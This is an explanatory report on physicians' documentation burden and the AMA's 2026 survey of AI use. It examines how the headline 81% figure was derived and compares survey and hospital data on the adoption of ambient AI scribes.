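# Clinical documentation and ambient AI scribes in the AMA's 2026 physician survey

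## Why physicians spend so much time on records

Clinical documentation is the written record of what the patient complained of, what the clinician found and concluded, and what should happen next. US physicians write much of it themselves at a computer, which takes up a good part of their working day. Software companies now sell ambient AI scribes, which record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft the clinical note. The clinician then edits the draft and signs it.

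The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, has surveyed doctors about such tools since 2023. It brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies, lobbies for physicians, advises health systems on staff well-being and publishes the medical journal *JAMA*. The AMA uses the term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" to stress that the software assists physicians and does not replace them. In early 2026 it surveyed 1,692 physicians, and 81% said they use AI in their practices, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Writing and summarising records were among the most common uses. Physicians wanted help with that work before the software existed.

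### What a note is for

Physicians write notes primarily to inform the next clinician. A cardiologist who sees a patient in March needs to know what the family doctor changed in January, and why. The family doctor also needs that record, having seen many other patients since then.

US insurers, including Medicare, the federal programme for older people, pay for most office visits by level of complexity, so the note also has to justify the level the practice bills. Physicians can instead bill for the time they spent. Berg (2025) reports in *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* that Sutter Health, a Californian health system, teaches its doctors about this option as a way to cut "note bloat".

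A note is also legal evidence. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes how lawyers in a malpractice case can examine what the physician wrote, when, and whether anyone changed it later. Physicians have both billing and legal reasons to write more than the next clinician needs.

Clinicians now keep patient records, write notes, place orders and answer messages in software called the electronic health record (EHR). It holds diagnoses, medications, vital signs, laboratory results, immunisations and radiology reports, among other things. The share of office-based physicians with any EHR rose from 29.2% in 2006 to 78.4% in 2013 (Hing and Hsiao, 2014, *QuickStats*). The HITECH Act, a federal law of 2009, pushed the country towards electronic records. Sarraf and Ghasempour (2025), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on electronic health record-related burnouts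 among healthcare professionals*, list fewer medication errors and closer adherence to clinical guidelines as benefits of EHRs, and weigh these against the hours that clinicians spend documenting, reviewing and summarising.

### How the EHR logs time

The time physicians spend in the electronic health record (EHR) is unusually easy to measure because the software logs its use. US rules on health data require this audit log as a privacy safeguard, so that a hospital can find out who looked at whose chart. Researchers later realized they could also use it to study how clinicians spend their day.

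The raw log lists timestamped events, such as someone opening a note or sending a message, but not how long each activity took. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) describes two judgements an analyst must make to turn these events into durations. The first is which activity an event belongs to. If a physician opens a lab result while answering a patient's message, that could count as chart review or inbox work. The second is how to treat gaps, since a physician who goes three minutes without a click could be reading carefully or away from the computer.

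EHR vendors now make these decisions themselves and show the results to hospital managers on dashboards. Epic, whose data underlie many of the scribe studies, calls its system Signal. Signal counts time as active while the user types or moves the mouse, and stops counting after five seconds without either, as Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues explain in *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (2024). That rule excludes lunch breaks, but probably also some silent reading. This could matter for AI scribes because they replace typing, which Signal counts almost fully, with checking a draft, which it may count only in part.

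After-hours work is harder to measure because vendors and researchers define it in different ways, some by time of day and others by the clinician's appointments. Among the 22 studies that used time of day, Rule and colleagues counted seven different time windows.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Epic, "pajama time" | 5:30 pm to 7 am on weekdays, plus weekend time outside scheduled appointments |
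| Epic, time outside scheduled hours | On days with appointments, anything earlier than 30 minutes before the first or later than 30 minutes after the last |
| Epic, time on unscheduled days | All EHR time on days without appointments |
| Work outside work | The two previous measures added together |
| Cerner (another EHR vendor), after hours | 6 pm to 6 am on weekdays, plus all weekend time |

A physician who finishes notes at 5 pm after a last appointment at 3 pm has done "work outside work" but no "pajama time." Two studies can therefore report different after-hours savings without either being wrong. Few researchers have checked these measures against what clinicians do. Of the 102 articles that Rule and colleagues reviewed, eight reported any validation.

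### The size of the burden

The figure that researchers now quote is 2.3 hours of documentation per eight hours of patient care. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a study of AI scribes at five academic health systems that *JAMA* published in April 2026, give it in their opening sentence. They took it from Holmgren and colleagues, who had analysed the logs of 200,081 physicians at 396 organisations between November 2021 and April 2022. This was every US physician in outpatient care who used Epic. (The AMA has a hand in both papers. Sinsky works there, and one of the authors of the 2026 study is a past AMA president.)

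Eight hours of patient care is a unit for comparing part-time and full-time clinicians, not a working day. For a physician who books patients for 20 hours a week, the analyst divides all of that week's EHR time, including evenings and weekends, by 20 and multiplies by eight.

Physicians spent 5.8 hours in the EHR per eight scheduled hours. Documentation was the largest part, at 40%. Reading charts took another 1.1 hours, while orders, the inbox and everything else took about 0.8 hours each. So even a scribe whose drafts needed no checking would leave physicians with more than half of their EHR work.

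Time in the EHR varies widely by specialty. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, infectious disease specialists logged 8.4 hours in the EHR, primary care physicians 7.3, orthopaedic surgeons 3.3 and anaesthesiologists 2.5. The five academic systems in the 2026 study began above the national average, with roughly 2.6 hours of documentation and 3.5 hours of work outside work. One likely reason is that academic physicians see fewer patients, so the same desk work is spread over fewer scheduled hours.

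In the national data, 3.4 of the 5.8 hours fell within clinic hours. Another 1.2 came before or after clinic on days with appointments, and 1.3 on days with none. About 42% of EHR time was therefore outside scheduled clinic hours. Some of it is surely evening work at home, but Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the logs to distinguish this from work done on a weekday morning that an employer has set aside for paperwork.

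Physicians' own accounts fill part of that gap. Berg reports that in AMA data for 2024, 22.5% of physicians said they spent more than eight hours a week on the EHR outside normal working hours, up from 20.9% the year before. Physicians' average working week fell from 59 hours to 57.8 over the same period. An earlier national survey, from 2019, found that physicians averaged 1.84 hours a day of documentation outside work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians spending nearly 2 hours a day on EHR tasks outside work*. Physicians made these estimates from memory, and may well round up when tired. Like the logs, though, the estimates indicate that a large share of the work happens outside clinic.

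Time spent on records has also grown. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) cites a study of 141 primary care physicians whose EHR time per eight scheduled hours rose by 7.8% from the years before the pandemic to 2022–23. Time spent on inbox messages, which a scribe that drafts visit notes does not handle, rose by 24.4%.

### Burnout

Health systems buy scribes partly to save time and partly in the hope of reducing burnout, a syndrome that develops under prolonged stress at work. Its usual components are emotional exhaustion, detachment from the people one works with or for (depersonalisation), and a sense of achieving little.

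Researchers measure burnout with questionnaires, so every burnout rate depends on the questionnaire and cutoff they use. The long-established Maslach Burnout Inventory scores the three components of burnout separately, but studies of AI scribes more often use shorter questionnaires. The Mini-Z, a brief survey of working conditions, has a single burnout question with five possible answers. Respondents apply their own definition of burnout, and anyone who picks the third answer ("I am beginning to burn out") or a worse one counts as burned out. The Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index has sixteen items. Ten cover work exhaustion and interpersonal disengagement and make up its burnout score, and the other six measure how rewarding people find their work.

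The measured burnout rate depends heavily on the cutoff. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians the Mini-Z burnout question before they received a scribe. About 52% were burned out at the usual cutoff, and 18% at a cutoff one step higher. The wording of the question also matters. In the 2024 survey *Physician Well-Being, Burnout Symptoms, and Workplace Characteristics Among CARRA-Member Pediatric Rheumatologists*, 64.0% said they had felt burned out from work in the past month, while 48.3% reported a symptom of burnout on the Mini-Z.

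The AMA's *Physician burnout rates are falling, specialty gaps remain* puts the share of physicians with one or more burnout symptoms at 48.2% for 2023, 43.2% for 2024 and 41.9% for 2025. This latest national figure is based on nearly 19,000 responses, all from 106 health systems that chose to take part in the AMA's staff assessment. Employers who measure burnout may also do more about it, so the true national rate could be higher.

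*Changes in Burnout and Satisfaction With Work-Life Integration in Physicians* (Shanafelt, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a burnout rate of 45.2% in a more representative sample from 2023, close to the 45.5% found in 2011. The rate had fallen to 38.2% in 2020, then risen to 62.8% in 2021, during the pandemic. Most of the recovery from that peak came before AI scribes were common; the five systems in the 2026 *JAMA* study introduced theirs from June 2023 onwards. Comparisons of burnout before and after a scribe is introduced therefore start from a rate that was already falling.

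Record-keeping is clearly associated with burnout, but how much of the burnout it causes is less certain than sellers of AI scribes suggest. Wolfe and Welsh cite a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which clinicians who spent more than six hours a week on the EHR outside work had 2.4 times the odds of burnout. Berg (2026) notes in *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* that when the AMA asked physicians about sources of stress, they named poor EHR systems along with thin staffing, administrative tasks and doubts about leadership.

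However, burnout does not consistently rise with EHR time across specialties. Infectious disease physicians, who had the most EHR time of any specialty in the national logs, had the lowest burnout rate in the AMA's 2025 data, at 23.3%. Nephrologists ranked third for EHR time and had the second-lowest burnout rate. Emergency physicians, who work in shifts without scheduled appointments, had the highest, at 49.8%. These comparisons are between different groups of doctors in different years, so they cannot show how getting an hour back each evening would affect an individual doctor. They suggest that EHR time is one of several causes of burnout.

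### Typing, dictation and human scribes

Physicians had ways to speed up their notes long before AI. Of the 263 clinicians Olson and colleagues studied, 85% used templates or "dot phrases" (short codes that expand into blocks of standard text), 83% typed by hand, and 47% dictated, so most evidently combined methods. Templates are fast, but they fill notes with text that nobody wrote for that patient. Physicians who dictate must still compose the whole note, usually after the patient has left.

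Only 16% had a human scribe, a person who sits in on the visit or listens remotely and writes the note as it unfolds. Ambient AI scribes imitate this method. Wolfe and Welsh summarise a 2015 study of two emergency departments in which scribes cut the share of a shift that clinicians spent documenting from 44% to 28%, while the share spent with patients rose from 37% to 48%. However, Olson and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that scribing did not reliably reduce after-hours documentation.

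Cost and staffing were the main limits on human scribes. An employer has to recruit, train and supervise each scribe and replace those who leave, and one scribe can serve only one clinician at a time. Some health systems have looked for cheaper arrangements. Sutter Health, for example, trained the medical assistants who already chaperoned its obstetrician-gynaecologists' visits to take notes as well. That works when an assistant is present anyway, but most office visits don't have one. A health system can switch on scribe software for all its clinicians at once.

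## What the AMA survey counted as using AI

The claim that 81% of US physicians use AI comes from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 participants between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The largest group, a quarter of participants, worked in primary care. The others came from hospital-based, medical and surgical specialties, paediatrics, psychiatry, and obstetrics and gynaecology. About 38% worked in group practices, 24% in hospitals, 11% in solo practice and 9% in medical schools. The median respondent had practised for 20 years since finishing training and spent 35 hours a week on direct patient care.

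The AMA had asked physicians similar questions twice before, surveying 1,081 in August 2023 and 1,183 in autumn 2024. It ran no survey in 2025, although it calls the series annual in its press release.

### How 72% became 81%

The AMA measured adoption with a single question. It gave physicians a list of 17 applications of AI, such as documenting visits, translating or assisting with a diagnosis, and asked which they "currently incorporate into" their practice. Physicians could select all that applied, choose "none of the above", or answer that they were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

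Of the 1,342 physicians who answered, 72% selected at least one application, 9% were unsure and 19% selected none. The AMA added the 72% and the 9% to get 81%.

Next to the chart, the AMA describes the 81% fairly carefully, as physicians "reporting any awareness or use of AI". In the summary at the front of the same report, it writes that these physicians "currently use AI in a professional context", and in the press release that they "use AI in their practices". *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), a story for the AMA's news service, calls 81% the "use rate".

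But none of the 9% told the AMA that they used AI. Some may use it unknowingly because their hospital built it into the EHR without drawing much attention to it. Others may work in a practice that has no AI but have never asked. In its notes on method, the AMA defines explicit AI use as selecting at least one named application, and treats uncertainty separately, as a measure of "awareness and visibility". By that definition, 72% of physicians used AI.

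Even the 72% is a little ambiguous, because "your practice" can mean either a physician's own work or the organisation where the physician works. The AMA told respondents to answer for their "primary practice environment", which suggests the organisation. A physician whose clinic runs a chatbot for patients could reasonably report AI use without ever having used the chatbot. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) describes the 81% as physicians whose healthcare organisation uses AI "in some capacity". This description fits the data better than the press release's does, but it still assumes that the unsure physicians' employers had AI.

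The question also leaves physicians to decide what software counts as AI. In its first report, the AMA (2023) asked separately about ChatGPT and similar commercial chatbots, and 22% of physicians said they used one at work at least occasionally. Since 38% selected at least one application that year, at least 16% of the sample had other software in mind. They could have meant translation tools or diagnostic aids that predate chatbots.

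A tick also doesn't show how much a physician uses a tool. A physician who runs an ambient scribe at every visit counts the same towards the 72% as one who asks a chatbot to summarise a research paper every other month. The AMA published frequency figures only for personal use outside work, where about three-quarters of physicians used AI at least weekly.

News outlets mostly took the larger number. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* and The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* both reported 81% as current use. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reported 72% instead, and compared it with 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (TechTarget also put the number of physicians polled at 2,051, a figure that appears nowhere in the AMA's report.)

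### Comparing the three waves

The AMA's figure for 2024 has the same problem, and a bigger one, because twice as many physicians were unsure that year.

| | August 2023 | Autumn 2024 | January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who answered the question | 1,081 | 1,183 | 1,342 |
| Applications on the list | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Ticked at least one | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what their practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
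| None | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| Figure the AMA publicised | 38% | 66% | 81% |

The 2023 survey had no option for physicians who were unsure. The AMA's 38% for that year therefore counts only physicians who selected at least one item, while its later figures of 66% and 81% also count those who were unsure. Excluding the unsure gives a closer comparison: 38%, 48% and 72%.

If only physicians who ticked an application are counted, AI use rose by 10 points between 2023 and 2024 and then by 24 points. The surveys were a little over a year apart each time, so explicit use grew more than twice as fast in the second period. In the publicised series, AI use rose by 28 points and then by 15, so adoption appears to slow down.

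The difference is large enough to mislead anyone who relied on the 2024 figure. Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, again for the AMA's news service, announced a "78% jump" in one year. But going from 38% to 66% is a rise of 74%, and from 38% to 48% it is 26%. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey of doctors who care for hospital inpatients, has since cited the 66% as AI use without qualification.

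The 38%, 48% and 72% are not perfectly comparable either. Once the AMA offered an "unsure" option, some physicians who would have guessed in 2023 may have chosen it instead, which would make the growth from 2023 to 2024 look smaller than it was.

The longer list in 2026, by contrast, could have raised the 72%, but probably not by much. The AMA added clinical chatbots for patients and virtual patient simulations for training, which would raise the figure only if some physicians selected a new item and nothing else. The seven applications for which the AMA published 2026 shares were all on the list in 2023.

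A more serious difficulty is that physicians may have become better at recognising AI. The AMA warns that differences between years may reflect this as well as real adoption. A doctor whose EHR already suggested replies to patients in 2024 might have been unsure then whether that was AI, but reported using it in 2026. The share of physicians who were unsure fell by nine points between the two surveys. Even if that whole drop came from physicians who had been using AI all along and had since realised it, explicit use would still have risen by 15 points for other reasons.

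### Who did not answer

If the 1,342 physicians were a random sample, the 72% figure would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way, for a range of roughly 70% to 74%. That margin is 1.96 times the standard error, which is about 1.2 points. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share (0.72) and n is the number of physicians (1,342).

However, 350 of the 1,692 participants did not answer the question. In 2023 and 2024 the AMA used only completed questionnaires. In 2026 it also accepted partial ones if the physician had answered enough of the questions, and it calculated each percentage from those who answered that question. The number of respondents therefore varies by topic, as Fierce Healthcare points out.

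Non-users may have been more likely to skip a question about using AI. About 966 of the 1,692 physicians ticked at least one application, so if none of the 350 who skipped the question used AI, the share of users would be 57%, still nine points above the 2024 figure. If all 350 used AI, the share would be 78%, still below 81%.

The true effect is probably much smaller than the extreme case, because the number of answers falls gradually from topic to topic. Nearly everyone answered the questions on general attitudes to AI and on personal use (1,685 or more), while 1,603 answered those on AI's expected effects, 1,419 on regulation, 1,342 on use at work and 1,163 on loss of skills. It looks as if respondents gave up partway through a long questionnaire, but the AMA does not publish the order of the questions, so it is hard to be sure.

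Who agreed to take part is a bigger unknown. For 2026, the AMA did not publish a response rate or report how many physicians it invited, where it found their names, or whether it weighted the answers to match the profession. For the 2023 survey, it did name its source, its Physician Professional Data file.

Federal statisticians have published all of this for a survey of a similar size. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) surveys physicians about their EHRs and draws its sample from the AMA's master file and an equivalent list of osteopathic physicians. The *2024 National Electronic Health Records Survey (NEHRS) Technical Documentation* (2025) accounts for all 16,633 physicians in the sample. Only 1,725, about one in ten, completed the survey. The official response rate is 47.4% because the agency excludes ineligible physicians and estimates how many of those with unknown status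 would have been eligible. It then gives more weight to respondents from regions and specialties where fewer people replied.

Without such figures, readers cannot tell how far the AMA's respondents differ from other physicians. A survey about AI may well attract people with strong views on it. *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* reports on a survey of American College of Emergency Physicians members, only 2% of whom responded. The researchers warn that physicians who were more interested in AI, or more worried about it, may have been more likely to take part. They add that respondents may not know what tools their own institutions have, and the AMA's 81% includes the same uncertainty.

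Self-selection of this kind distorts the estimated share of physicians using AI more than the growth in that share. If AI enthusiasts were overrepresented to a similar degree in all three waves, each percentage would be too high, but the growth between them would still be real. Self-selection alone could produce a 24-point rise only if the mix of respondents changed a lot between waves.

### What the average of 2.3 means

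The AMA also reports that physicians used an average of 2.3 applications in 2026, up from 1.1 in 2023. It presents this as evidence that physicians are using AI for a broader range of tasks, but it does not specify which physicians the average covers, so the increase may not show that.

The AMA's average of 2.3 applications must cover all respondents, not only the 72% who ticked at least one. Adding up the shares of physicians who ticked each application gives the average number of ticks per respondent. The seven shares that the AMA published for 2026, from 39% for research summaries down to 17% for assistive diagnosis, add up to 179%, or 1.79 ticks per respondent. If 2.3 were the average among only the 72%, the average across all respondents would be 2.3 × 0.72, or about 1.66, which is less than the 1.79 for just seven of the 17 applications.

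The 2.3 must therefore be an average over everyone who answered, including those who ticked nothing. The other ten applications would then account for the remaining 0.5 ticks per respondent, an average of about 5% of respondents for each application, which is plausible.

The 2023 data confirm this reading. The AMA published the shares for all 15 applications that year, and they add up to 114%. That total matches the reported average of 1.1 if the average covers all 1,081 respondents, including the 62% who used none.

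Dividing by the share of users gives the average for those who did use AI:

- In 2023, 1.14 ÷ 0.38 = 3.0 applications per user.
- In 2026, 2.3 ÷ 0.72 = 3.2 applications per user.

So the average doubled mainly because far more physicians used AI. The average per user rose only slightly, which could be due to rounding or to the two extra items on the list. Long-standing users may have branched out while newcomers started with one or two tools, leaving the average per user about the same, but the AMA would have to publish its data by individual physician to show that.

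### Other surveys from the same years

The American Academy of Family Physicians and Rock Health surveyed 1,267 primary care physicians and other clinicians between September and November 2024, around the time of the AMA's second wave. Half had used AI for at least one task at work, according to Waldren (2025), in *Survey*. This is close to the AMA's explicit count of 48% and well below its headline figure of 66%, although primary care clinicians are only part of the AMA's sample.

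The nearest comparison for the 2026 wave is a survey by Doximity, an online network for US medical professionals that has its own AI tools. Doximity asked its members directly whether they were currently using AI in their practice. In March and April 2025, 47% said yes, and between November 2025 and January 2026, 63% did. The later figure is nine percentage points below the AMA's 72% and 18 below its 81%.

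Several things could explain the nine-point gap. The AMA's list of 17 applications may remind physicians of tools they would not otherwise think of as AI, whereas Doximity asked a yes-or-no question first. Doximity also covered only 15 specialties, which did not include emergency medicine, radiology or most kinds of surgery, and it cautions that its respondents do not represent the whole profession. Its lower figure is still a useful check on the AMA's, because a company with a commercial interest in AI and a self-selected membership would probably not understate use.

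Doximity's figures also support the AMA's finding of rapid growth, rising 16 points in well under a year. That growth has continued since the AMA's survey closed. In August, *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) reported on a newer Doximity survey in which more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly for clinical or administrative work. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on another survey that found a surge in use during 2026. The AMA's 72% is therefore best read as a figure for January 2026, and the share is probably higher now.

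## Which professional uses physicians reported, and where scribes appear

The AMA published figures for seven of the 17 applications on its 2026 list. Each figure is a percentage of everyone who answered the question, including physicians who used no AI. A physician who ticked three applications counts in three rows. The AMA gives only a label for each application, so the descriptions here follow the labels' ordinary meaning.

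| Use, in the AMA's words | What the software does | Autumn 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | Condenses journal articles and treatment guidelines, often in reply to a question | 13% | 39% |
| Creation of discharge instructions, care plans, and/or progress notes | Drafts advice for a patient going home, a plan of treatment, or an update on a patient's condition | 20% | 30% |
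| Documentation of billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes | Drafts the record of a visit or suggests the codes for billing it | 21% | 28% |
| Generation of chart summaries | Condenses what is already in a patient's record | 12% | 28% |
| Generation of draft responses to patient portal messages | Drafts replies to messages that patients send through the practice's website or app | 9% | 19% |
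| Translation services | Translates between the clinician's language and the patient's | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | Suggests diagnoses for the physician to consider | 12% | 17% |

Documentation led physicians' reported professional uses of AI in 2024, with visit notes first and discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes one percentage point behind. By early 2026, the share using AI for research summaries had tripled, moving that use from fourth place to first. Only 6% of physicians had used AI for research summaries in 2023, according to the AMA.

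The share of physicians using AI for visit notes rose from 21% of 1,183 respondents in 2024 to 28% of 1,342 in 2026, a rise too large to be explained by chance alone. If both samples were random, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂, where p is the share and n the number of respondents in each year. This is 1.7 points, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.3. The true rise would then be between about 4 and 10 points, ignoring any change in who chose to respond. Use for translation rose by 4 points with a margin of 2.9, so its growth is much less certain, especially as the AMA rounds to whole percentages.

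The share of physicians who reported using AI for visit notes rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, but their share of AI users did not rise. In 2024, 48% of physicians reported at least one use of AI, so those who used it for visit notes made up 44% of AI users. In 2026, 72% reported at least one use, and the visit-note share was 39%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the figures suggest that visit notes grew because more physicians took up AI of some kind. By contrast, research summaries rose from 27% of AI users to 54%.

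One likely reason is OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions from published research. O'Reilly passes on the company's own estimate that 40% of US doctors use it every day. That is hard to square with the AMA's survey, in which 39% used any AI for research summaries at any frequency. Either the company's estimate is too high or a good many of its users did not tick the box. (The AMA has an interest here, since its *JAMA* journals supply articles to OpenEvidence under a content agreement.)

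A research tool is also easier to start using than a scribe, because a physician can look up a guideline on a phone without entering anything about a patient, while a scribe has to record the patient. In the AMA survey, 71% of physicians were concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools that their institution had not provided, compared with 42% for tools that it had. Many would therefore wait for their employer to choose a scribe.

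### No line for ambient scribes

None of the seven items is an ambient AI scribe, and apparently none of the other ten is either, since scribes are not among the 15 items on the AMA's 2024 list or the two additions it described for 2026. A physician who uses a scribe at every visit therefore had to decide which item to report it under.

A family doctor would probably tick the item that mentions "visit notes". A hospital doctor whose scribe drafts daily inpatient updates might tick the one that mentions "progress notes". A doctor whose software drafts both kinds of note, or also drafts patient instructions, could tick both. A few may have ticked neither because they think of their scribe as a kind of dictation.

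Physicians who have no scribe also check the same two boxes. Software that suggests billing codes from a finished note fits the first item. A tool that drafts discharge instructions from the record fits the second, as does a general chatbot that turns a physician's rough notes into a care plan.

Other questionnaires cover these tools separately, including the American Hospital Association's (AHA) 2025 survey of hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73% of those hospitals used AI for "ambient documentation of clinical encounters", 45% used it to generate or suggest billing codes, and 34% used it to write discharge summaries. Evidently a hospital can have one of these tools without the others, and so can a physician.

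The AMA's figures imply that between 30% and 58% of physicians used AI to write notes of some kind. In the survey, 28% ticked visit notes and 30% ticked the other item. The combined share is 30% if everyone who ticked visit notes also ticked the other item, and 58% if nobody ticked both.

The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range. If ticking one item had no bearing on ticking the other among AI users, about 12% of all physicians would have ticked both, and 46% at least one. Physicians who let AI write one sort of document are presumably more willing to let it write another, which would increase the overlap and bring the share ticking at least one below 46%.

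An unknown share of that group used scribes. The AMA could narrow the range by publishing how many physicians selected both items, but that still would not separate scribes from chatbots and coding software.

In 2024 the two items stood at 21% and 20%, so between 21% and 41% of physicians selected at least one. That range overlaps with the 2026 range. Both items grew, so the combined share very likely grew too, but the published figures are not enough to calculate the increase.

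### What physicians want and expect

Many more physicians like the idea of AI documentation than use it. In its 2026 report the AMA notes that 57% to 58% were enthusiastic about tools that only 28% had in their practice. Two items stand at 28%, visit notes and chart summaries, and Today's Hospitalist's *Physician use of AI doubled since 2023* takes the remark to cover both. (The same article gives several of the AMA's 2024 shares as figures for 2023, which makes growth look slower than it was.)

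Enthusiasm for help with visit notes was already 54% in 2023 and 59% in 2024, the highest of any item in both years. Enthusiasm for chart summaries was 47% in 2024 and has since caught up. In the 2024 survey, 80% of physicians also considered AI for visit notes relevant to their practice, more than for any other item. The change between the surveys was in how many physicians had such a tool.

The AMA also asked physicians when they expected to start using each application, but only if they had rated it at least 3 out of 5 for relevance. Its chart of expected use by the end of 2026 is based on 1,040 physicians, and the percentages include those who already had the tool. The table compares these expectations with actual use and with what physicians predicted in autumn 2024 for the following year.

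| Use | Using or expecting to within a year, asked in autumn 2024 | Using in early 2026 | Using or expecting to by end of 2026 (relevant uses only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research summaries | 55% | 39% | 70% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 56% | 30% | 65% |
| Chart summaries | 52% | 28% | 64% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 55% | 28% | 61% |
| Translation | 57% | 18% | 57% |
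| Draft replies to patients | 55% | 19% | 50% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 51% | 17% | 45% |

The AMA's top ten applications for 2026 also included automating requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance (43%), predicting health risks and outcomes (41%), and giving patients recommendations and advice on self-care (40%).

The 61% for visit notes leaves out physicians who saw little use for such a tool, so it is not the share of all physicians who expected to have one by December. As a rough lower estimate, 61% of 1,040 is about 634 physicians, or 47% of the 1,342 who answered the question about current use. Even 47% would be a big jump from 28% in under a year.

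Physicians have predicted jumps like this before. In August 2023, 39% said they were using AI for visit notes or would be within a year, but 15 months later only 21% were using it. In autumn 2024, 55% said the same, and by early 2026, 28% were using it. Both times, actual use was about half of what physicians had predicted. The AMA does not specify whether it also limited the 2024 question to relevant uses. If it did, and 80% of physicians answered for visit notes, the 55% would equal 44% of all physicians, which is still far above 28%.

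Research summaries came closest to the forecast, and they also depend least on an employer. Physicians may have wanted AI for visit notes but misjudged when their organisation would buy it, so the 61% is better read as a measure of interest.

### Surveys that ask about scribes

Doximity's *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026) comes closest to counting the physicians who use scribes. It includes a category for voice-based documentation, "such as ambient listening or AI scribes". The share of surveyed physicians using such tools rose from 20% in spring 2025 to 29% in the winter of 2025–26. Literature search rose from 22% to 35% over the same period and was more common than documentation, as it was in the AMA's data.

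Doximity reports a total of 3,151 physicians but not the size of each survey wave. AI use was 47% in the first wave, 63% in the second and 54% overall, which implies about 1,800 physicians in the first wave and 1,400 in the second. With groups of that size, the margin of error on a nine-point rise is about three points, again assuming random samples.

The wording "such as" could include other voice tools, so some physicians may have counted AI dictation. Doximity also left out radiology and some other specialties that involve little conversation with patients. Both would tend to make 29% too high an estimate for all US physicians. TechTarget reports that neurologists and gastroenterologists were among the most frequent users of ambient documentation.

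Doximity's 29% and the AMA's 28% for visit notes cover overlapping but different categories. The AMA's includes billing software and chatbots, while Doximity's includes only tools that work by voice, so their agreement is partly coincidence and one figure doesn't confirm the other. Both are still compatible with about a quarter of physicians using a scribe at the start of 2026.

Doximity also asked physicians which uses interested them, whether or not they had tried them. Voice documentation interested 79%, slightly fewer than literature search (87%), patient support letters (86%) or patient education materials (84%). Doximity's percentages may be much higher than the AMA's because physicians can be interested in a use without being enthusiastic about it. The gap between interest and use was 50 percentage points for voice documentation and 52 for literature search, so a gap of this size is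 not specific to scribes.

A November 2026 Doximity survey found that more than half of physicians now use AI daily, according to Vaidya. The share was about 47% in the winter wave (74% of the 63% who used AI at all). Vaidya also reports that physicians increasingly use AI for clinical questions as well as paperwork, so scribes may not explain the rise in daily use.

The figures for hospitals are far higher. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) found that 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals using Epic, the largest US vendor of EHRs, had installed a scribe or were installing one (62.6%). The data came from Epic rather than from a survey of hospitals. Epic let the researchers see which customers had installed or were installing any of the 12 ambient products listed in June 2025 on its online marketplace for other companies' software. DAX Copilot,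 Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of the installations.

Those 1,744 hospitals are 27% of the 6,561 in the study, which doesn't count scribes at hospitals with other EHRs. After adjusting for size, location, finances and other characteristics, Yang and Graetz estimated that 70% of non-profit hospitals on Epic had adopted scribes, compared with 29% of for-profit ones. Hospitals with higher operating margins were also more likely to have a scribe, which is consistent with cost being an obstacle.

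The AHA's 73% is the newest national figure, published in October 2026 from answers given between April and October 2025. It covers hospitals using any EHR. The AHA asked each hospital's chief executive to have the person who knew most about its health IT complete the questionnaire. Of the eligible hospitals, 55% responded. Richwine and colleagues analysed 2,203 hospitals, weighting them to resemble hospitals nationally in size, ownership, region and other respects.

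The AHA's figure of 73% for all hospitals seems hard to reconcile with Yang and Graetz's 62.6% for hospitals on Epic, because Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals on Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI. Timing explains some of the discrepancy, since many hospitals answered the AHA after June. Yang and Graetz would also have missed any scribe that a hospital built itself or bought outside Epic's marketplace. Hospitals with AI to report may also have been more willing to respond to the AHA, and weighting by size and region cannot fully correct for that.

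In both studies, scribes spread quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine found in an earlier study that 32% of hospitals used generative AI integrated with the EHR in 2024, and a further 25% planned to within a year. By 2025, 61% used it, more than the 57% implied by those plans, whereas physicians did not exceed their plans. The 2025 figure is 77% if it includes generative AI not integrated with the EHR, which the earlier study did not cover.

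A third institutional figure comes from *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026), an analysis published by the trade site HIT Consultant. It puts adoption of AI note-taking at 68%, based on a survey of executives at 120 health systems by the research firm Eliciting Insights. A health system is an organisation that runs hospitals, clinics or both, often dozens of them.

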